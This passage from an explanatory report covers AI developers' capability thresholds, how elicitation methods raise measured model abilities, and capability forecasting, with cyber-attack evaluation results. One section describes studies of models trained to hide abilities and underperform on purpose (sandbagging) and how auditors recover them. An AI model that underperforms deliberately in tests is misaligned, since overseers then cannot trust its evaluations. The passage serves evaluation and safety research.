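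- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and for concerning behavior by employees or AI systems
- systematic tests of whether its models have harmful tendencies
- internal attempts to get around its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bounty program does
- risk reports on the progress of this work, with review by at least one outside expert

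Some of this work had begun well before the determination. For example, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. The policy describes such goals as public targets, not firm commitments.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because a developer that stops while others continue could leave the least careful companies in the lead. It has promised to follow them only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It also said in April that it remained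 free to pause development even when its policy didn't require a pause.

The November determination therefore seems to have had little immediate effect. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry as of November 12 was the August risk report. Someone who followed Anthropic's safety publications but not its share offering could easily have missed the news.

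It is unclear how meeting the threshold on a forecast would affect outside review. The policy's section on outside review has a category of "highly capable" models, which Anthropic intends the AI research threshold to match. But if the company has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it may not yet have a model in that category. Any stricter review requirement for such models would then start only when one existed, and the company would lose part of the lead time that a forecast is meant to provide.

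### Why an observed doubling comes too late

Anthropic's best argument for letting a forecast meet the threshold is its own record. It admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. Much of the evidence, it wrote in the prospectus, "is derived from lagging indicators". The index of abilities rises only when a new model is ready to test, and by then the faster research behind that model is months old.

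Noise in the scores delays detection further. Suppose the developer whose index normally rises by 10 points a year doubles its pace, and any model's score may be off by 3 points in either direction. After three months, the index is only 2.5 points higher than it would otherwise have been, which the developer can't distinguish from error. After a year the gap is 10 points and hard to miss, but by then the company has made two years of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement has the same weakness.

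A forecast can also use evidence that released models can't provide. A company's staff can see how well models in training are doing, how much of the research AI already performs and how much computing power will arrive next quarter. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it examine, which included internal benchmark scores and forecasts of a future model's results. A company surely uses such information in business decisions, so it would be strange to ignore it in a safety decision.

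Forecasts are also hard to leave out because of the kind of danger involved. A weapons threshold concerns something a model can help a person do, and testers can at least attempt a version of it. Doubling the pace of research may do no immediate harm. The danger is in what it leads to, which is why Anthropic requires the trend to look likely to cause further acceleration. Even a company that insisted on an observed doubling would have to predict that further acceleration was likely, and it would also have to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI.

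### What outsiders cannot check

The weakness of the November determination is that Anthropic disclosed little about the forecast behind it. As Zinner points out, the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing. METR wrote that, overall, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

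Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the same reason could be given for withholding almost any convincing evidence for such a rating. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might have disagreed even after seeing it.

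The word "expect" is also very loose, because the policy doesn't give a minimum probability or a time limit. A developer that believed in 2023 that AI would double the pace of research by 2030 could have claimed, on the same wording, that it had already met the threshold. Such a claim wouldn't be useful, so Anthropic must have meant something much nearer, as "imminently" suggests, but the policy lets the company decide how near. According to the policy, Anthropic also cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether it has passed a threshold.

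Incentives could distort a forecast in either direction. A week after the determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out terms for selling 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. To some investors, a warning that AI is about to double the pace of research looks like a promise of growth. But a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to disclose a risk early. Neither motive shows that the forecast was wrong, but both make it hard to tell how much of the change in wording came from new evidence and how much from legal caution.

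Under the current policy, meeting the AI research threshold doesn't stop anyone's work, so forecasters have little reason to keep an estimate just below it. An Anthropic employee had warned of that temptation in 2024. The mild consequences also make it easier to declare the threshold met, but a declaration that changes little gives outsiders less reason to believe that the company has prepared for what it expects.

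Anthropic could make such a determination easier to judge, without revealing its methods, by stating a probability and a date. For example, it could give an 80% chance that its index will rise at least twice as fast as the old baseline over the next twelve months. METR has already seen forecasts for a future model. Once that model exists, METR could report whether the model's results matched them, even if the figures stayed secret.

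## How much a model's abilities can rise after it has been tested

Nobody can yet check Anthropic's forecast about models it hasn't built, but researchers can measure how much better an existing model performs when they try harder to get results from it. The larger that gain, the sooner a rating of the model's present ability becomes misleading.

The gains can come from better prompts and scaffolding, more computation on each task, repeated attempts, or fine-tuning. A tester with enough time and money can try the known methods before the developer issues a rating, so some of the apparent later gains are abilities that a longer test would have found. The tester can only guess how much people will gain from methods that nobody has invented yet.

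### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure all such gains on one scale, the increase in training computation a model would need to do equally well without the technique. If a model trained with 10 units of computation does as well with a web browser as an unaided model trained with 50, the browser is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation.

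| Technique | Worth this much more training computation | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26-fold on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9-fold on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Training it to use a web browser | Over 13-fold on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
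| Running it as an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10-fold on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | Over 26-fold on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On some tasks, a single technique could therefore have used up the sixfold buffer that Anthropic adopted that year. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers use safety buffers for this reason.

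These figures are a poor guide to how much a model released in 2026 will gain. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator improves at arithmetic and not much else. Developers now apply many of these techniques before they test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker could not gain much just by adding a browser.

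### Better prompts and scaffolding

A new scaffold can greatly raise a model's score. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had to exploit flaws in software. It exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Another team then built a scaffold called Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

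More recent models' scores also depend on their scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Claude model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds.

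The scaffold's design probably contributed less than the full 28 points. Starace left out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two.

METR found almost no effect in a similar comparison. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the specialized ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, because critics suspected that METR's scaffolds were limiting models' performance. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's in only 14.5%.

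The two findings are compatible, because a better scaffold helps most when the original one was poor. GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly because its first testers had not given it a scaffold suited to the task, whereas METR compared competent scaffolds with each other. A developer that has already tried several good scaffolds can expect its users to find smaller gains, though METR's result does not rule out someone inventing a much better one.

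Testers also can't assume that the scaffold that worked best on the last model will work best on the next one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard that runs 18 models with different scaffolds. In some cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. But on GAIA, the same switch helped some models and made others worse. They recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it with several scaffolds and taking the best result.

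### More computation on each task

A model that works on a problem for longer uses more tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. Testers usually cap the number of tokens to save money. If the model is still making progress when it reaches the cap, the score understates what the model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most thorough measurements of 2026 on how much a model's abilities can rise after testing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than testers normally allow. They ran each model ten times on every task and did not limit how many answers it could submit.

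| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by typed command) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
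| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains in the first two rows varied widely between models. The two programming tests gained little partly because testers already allow so many tokens on them. Similarly, when METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times its usual 8 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

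McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data from 71 hacking puzzles, where, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete 80% of the time rises from about two hours of expert work at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

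The extra tokens are cheap. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to take it over a capability threshold. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens. An attempt would then cost roughly $130 if the cost rose in proportion, which an attacker can afford for a valuable target.

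AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on attacks against two simulated networks and found no plateau in performance as the token limit rose. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

This could be a rise in ability after the test or a flaw in the test itself. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes using more compute to do a given task better from using more because the task is bigger, just as a human worker would need more time for a bigger task. AISI found that the tokens a hacking or programming task requires grow roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A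 model with 2.5 million tokens will therefore often run out partway through a ten-hour task. In that case the two-hour estimate mostly reflects the token cap, and a rating that relied on it would already have been wrong when the developer issued it.

Some of the gain arrives later because computing gets cheaper. An attack that costs $50,000 in tokens this year may be too expensive for most criminals, but many more could afford it at a tenth of the price, even with the same model and techniques.

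Giving a model more tokens improves its performance only up to a point. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, treats a model's ability as a curve of its score against spending, and judges that on most tasks today the curve flattens sooner for AI agents than for people. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance leveled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. Before that point, making up for a tenfold cut in training computation took about 25 times as much computation per task. At that rate, using 12 times as much computation per task would be equivalent to a sixfold increase in training computation. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was twentyfold, so even with diminishing returns, a low token cap in the original test could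 hide a larger gain than Anthropic's old buffer allowed for.

AISI's results also suggest that testers should keep raising their token limits. Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of its hacking tests much, because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a limit that was ample for one model may be too low for its successor.

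### More attempts

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the rate used in Anthropic's old autonomy test, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. After 22 attempts the chance is 90%.

A model's attempts at the same puzzle are rarely independent. If a model always solves one puzzle in ten and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 10%, and it stays at 10% even with ten attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI's results were closer to this pattern than to independence when it tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, on professional-level hacking puzzles in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. If every attempt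 had an independent 10% chance of success, 14 attempts at each would have been enough.

They thought hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group working in private, for example when searching public code for flaws. Against a live system, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing them among ten shorter ones. Dividing them raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, counting an answer as correct if any of the ten was. On the mathematics and programming tests it added only 3 to 6 points, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath because each attempt was too short. A tester therefore can't add the gain from many attempts to the gain from long ones when the number of tokens is fixed.

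Extra attempts help a model more when it gets feedback on whether each one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. This helps explain why extra attempts are more useful in a computer break-in than in biological design.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

When a model fails a test, testers usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to draw it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training small models to do their best only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password. Since they knew how well each model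 did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered.

When researchers fine-tuned the locked models on good examples, a single example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

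The method was less reliable when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked models improved but often stayed well short of their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. They also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples. This recovered most of the coding ability, but in mathematics it could fail when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer.

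This seriously limits tests of the most advanced models. If a model is better than any human expert at a task, nobody can write the examples that would bring out its full ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) supports the main result with a larger model. Researchers hid abilities in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, and training again brought them out. But the study had only ten models and one team of auditors, so its results can't establish how often the method would work. Its tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of the work involved in making a weapon. An ability hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one that is hard to reach for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many examples when they had built the password lock into a small model from the start of its training. Training on good examples might reveal the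 real ability of a model that deliberately underperformed in tests, but nobody can yet promise that it would.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open-weight model

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it did not know. OpenAI had to estimate how much gpt-oss could learn this way before it released the model's weights in August 2025, because anyone who downloaded them could train the model further.

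Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold in both areas.

In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

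The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. None of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already been trained extensively on work that requires these general skills, and the hacking training did not fix the weaknesses.

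According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. The evidence was strong for hacking but weaker for biology, because OpenAI considered o3 itself close to the biology threshold. Under the rule it had applied to ChatGPT agent weeks earlier, OpenAI would have needed to show that a model about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests was clearly below High.

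OpenAI also relied on a comparison with other open-weight models, and found that on most biology tests at least one already scored about as well as gpt-oss. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm one release adds. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only a little better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical.

They also listed reasons they might have underestimated the model. They had used simple scaffolds and fairly small training datasets, and had not restored the biology material that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. The hacking result may also no longer be a good guide to other models. Extra computation did little to improve gpt-oss, but AISI found that it produced large gains in models released only a few months later.

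### Can a test ever show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's best performance. They think more thorough testing can't solve this problem as long as people judge models only by their observed behavior.

The argument is logically correct, but it applies equally to a 2019 chatbot that can hardly finish a paragraph, and nobody treats that chatbot as a possible bioweapons adviser. The measured gains help explain why. They can be large, but they don't usually make a very weak model very strong unless the original test left out something basic. If Heron had scored 15 with good tools and plenty of tokens, a gain of 10 or even 28 points would leave it far below the danger mark of 70. From 58, a 28-point gain could take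 it past that mark. The argument therefore matters most for models near a threshold, where developers most need an answer.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that for misuse by people, a developer only has to consider what people can get the model to do. If testers can find every dangerous use that an attacker could, their failure to find one is good evidence that attackers won't find one either. This reasoning is harder to apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that testers failed to draw out.

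So a developer can't prove that a model will never do something, but it may be able to show that a certain kind of attacker is unlikely to manage it within a certain time. A credible claim of that kind would need several things:

- **A named attacker.** The developer should state the attacker's skills, budget and access to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only half marks on this point, because it listed its elicitation methods without showing that they matched what likely attackers would do.
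- **More effort than the attacker could make.** Testers should keep adding tokens and attempts until the score levels off, and they should try more than one method. HealthBench scores hardly moved when models worked for longer, but rose by 28 points when the same tokens paid for ten separate attempts.
- **A check on why the model failed.** *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a model's best performance matters more here than its average. It recommends small numbers of long, realistic tasks in which a person can step in when something irrelevant, such as a website's test for robots, blocks the model.
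- **A margin and an expiry date.** The margin allows for methods that people discover later, and the date limits how many of those discoveries it has to cover.

METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, by combining its test results with a reading of the model's written reasoning and information from OpenAI about elicitation and the tools the model could use. It concluded that the risk from the threats it studied was low, and its projection of further development covered six months. But the conclusion relied partly on what OpenAI told METR, and METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

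Suppose Heron's developer wants to make such a claim about criminals who can spend $10,000. It spends $100,000 on testing, tries five scaffolds, and finds that the score levels off at 64. It then adds 4 points for methods that people will discover in the next year, which brings the estimate to 68. The developer can now say that Heron is probably below the danger mark for those criminals until next January, but it can't say this about a government with $10 million to spend. The estimate is also only 2 points below the mark, so Heron could exceed it if the guess about new methods is wrong.

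### Models behind an interface and models anyone can download

That example assumes that the criminals can use Heron only through its developer's online service, so the developer decides whether they can fine-tune it, and on what. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction when they define what a model can do. They include abilities that a user could reach with a reasonable prompt, and exclude those that require the weights or fine-tuning access.

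| Source of gain | Online service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and scaffolds | Users can find them, but the developer can respond | Users can find them, and the developer can't stop their use |
| More tokens or attempts | The developer can set limits and look for suspicious use | Only the user's own computing power sets a limit |
| Fine-tuning | The developer can forbid it or check the training data | Anyone with the skill and hardware can do it |

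When a model is offered only as an online service, testers also have an advantage over attackers. They can use versions of the model that don't refuse and can fine-tune it on dangerous subjects, which ordinary users can't do. If the testers still fail, an attacker without this access will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart note that the advantage almost disappears once the weights are public, because attackers can then do whatever the testers did. Attackers also have years to do it, and can combine a new scaffold with cheaper computing and further training.

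A rating of present ability can therefore work reasonably well for an online model if the developer tests with generous limits and keeps retesting. A model with released weights needs a larger margin from the start.

If a developer judges an online model safe because outsiders can't fine-tune it, that conclusion holds only as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that AI companies' security was far from good enough to stop a determined state. Gundlach and colleagues add that scaffolds may need protection too, since a leaked one could improve several models at once. The scaffold behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, leaked by accident in March 2026.

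## How well near-term capabilities have been forecast

A developer can retest an existing model but has to predict what its next one will be able to do. On the early-warning reading, it needs those predictions to decide how far below the dangerous level of capability to set its threshold. On the forecast reading, the rating is itself a prediction. In both cases, the developer usually wants to know what a model will be able to do in a few months.

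### The main methods

One way to forecast capabilities is to plot models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and extend the trend line. Forecasters can plot the scores against release dates, which are public. A developer that knows how large its next model will be can plot them against training computation instead. Forecasts based on dates will be wrong if the whole field speeds up. Better algorithms can also throw off a forecast based on computation, because they let a smaller model do more.

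Scores also can't pass 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with gains that start slow, speed up, then slow again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits misreading such curves in early 2025. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is about as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. Forecasters also need to know which score indicates danger, even if they predict the score exactly.

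METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, has no such ceiling. *AI and Biological Risk*, a set of dated forecasts from shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, predicted that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by about April 2026. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every four months, so two more doublings would bring them to just over nine hours by then. The forecast was probably a little too cautious. Todd reports that by April, models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as *AI and Biological Risk* estimates, the 50% horizon was already about 12 hours.

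But the time horizon mainly measures software work, and a model that can complete long programming tasks may still give bad advice about growing a virus. *AI and Biological Risk* also used the time horizon to forecast that AI would help experts develop new biological weapons by late 2026, assuming that a model able to finish eight-hour tasks reliably could automate much of their work. It warned that such measures are "at best very weak proxies" for biological ability.

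Experts can forecast a threshold directly. A biologist, for example, can estimate when AI will be able to guide a novice. Experts can also account for factors that trend lines leave out, such as a planned change in training. But their forecasts can be very wrong. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

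Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests of current models can support reliable forecasts. The simpler, precursor skills that developers hope to see before a dangerous ability appears could arrive together with it if some third factor improves both. For hacking, a plausible third factor is general progress in programming and autonomy. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of such progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that becomes much better at recovering from its mistakes might gain the precursor skill and the dangerous one in the same training run.

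### OpenAI's warning about hacking

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a staged target and retrieve a hidden "flag". GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High threshold. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

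These scores are a poor basis for a numerical forecast because two points can't establish a trend, especially when one model is a general assistant and the other is a specialist programming model. The scores rose by 49 percentage points in three months, and another rise of that size would have taken them to an impossible 125%. An S-shaped curve would keep the forecast below 100%. The odds of solving a puzzle went from about 0.37 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1, and another increase by the same factor would give a score of 96%. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin is quoted identifying models' ability to work for long periods as the main reason for the warning.

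A score of 96% would not have settled the rating either, because a model could solve nearly every puzzle and still fall short of OpenAI's High level. That level requires a model to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions.

OpenAI's warning was a good reason to prepare, but its accuracy as a forecast is hard to judge. As Axios noted, OpenAI did not say when it expected the first High model. GPT-5.2-Codex then fell short of High, but this did not contradict the warning, because OpenAI had said only that each model "could" reach it. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which seemed to confirm the warning, but OpenAI made that decision itself and only as a precaution.

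### Why whole attacks can start to succeed suddenly

A break-in is a series of steps, and the attacker usually needs all of them to work. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the break-in 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed, out of 20 | Chance of completing the attack |
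|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds 11 percentage points to the chance of completing an attack, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70. Someone who tracked only the rate per step would see two similar improvements.

A forecaster who tracked errors would be less surprised. If the error rate per step halves every four months, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 36%, 60% and 78% over a year. That rise is fast, but anyone who knows the error rate and the number of steps can predict it. Real attacks are messier because some steps are much harder than others and a model can often go back and try another route. One very hard step can keep the number of complete attacks at zero while the average number of steps completed keeps rising.

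AISI saw something similar on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The averages alone don't show the change from never finishing to sometimes finishing, which is the change that matters most to a company with a weakly defended network.

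A failed test can also hide what a model is able to do. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

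AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many of the best practices for defense, and its designers had not planted a way in. In the results that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and both Astra models succeeded in every completed run:

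| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With 11 successes in 11 runs, testers can be 95% confident that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is above 76%, assuming the unfinished runs did not stop because the model was struggling. The models had their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The network had no active defenders, so the runs didn't test whether the models could avoid being caught. Matin had said in December 2025 that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks OpenAI was then worried about.

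AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". So the people who built the test also forecast poorly, even though they had months of results from earlier test networks and knew how hard the new one was.

The jump looks sudden partly because AISI scores each run only on whether it takes over the network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks of varying difficulty and found a large but less dramatic improvement. The average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On attacks against real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges, from 15% to 30% for medium ones and from 17% to 39% for hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "Elite".

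Graded results like these help developers forecast better because they show partial ability before a model can complete an attack. But the grades have to match what is difficult for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the model's results did little to show which challenges the next model would solve first.

An accurate description of today's model can also be a bad guide to its successor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found "clear limitations against hardened targets" and weaker performance on tasks that required long chains of reasoning. Zero Energy tests exactly these two areas. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

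AISI is cautious about extending its own trends. In its 2025 tests, models with public weights trailed the best models by six to ten months, and the gap had since narrowed. But AISI warned that this finding covered progress only up to February 2026 and did not show whether those models would repeat the later "jumps" by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Forecasts that named a threshold

Few people have published forecasts of a specific capability threshold that others can score. The best set comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

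| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

These are respectable forecasts for a year ahead. The largest error was in hacking, an area where OpenAI and Anthropic both have dangerous-capability thresholds or safeguards. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

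Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings under the 2023 version of its framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from Low to Medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would go from Medium to High. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened.

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and average the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts here score (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but on this evidence the respondents predicted ratings no better than someone who always says 50%, although they had predicted benchmark scores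 fairly well.

One reason is that a rating is a company's decision, so respondents had to guess what models would be able to do, how OpenAI would interpret ambiguous tests, and whether it would want to announce the result. Epoch AI thinks they mainly underestimated how much models could help novices in biology. But OpenAI's High rating that year was only a precaution, so someone who correctly predicted that nobody would demonstrate this capability in 2025 could still have been wrong about the rating. Respondents also had to predict a fourth rating, for persuasion, which nobody could score because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

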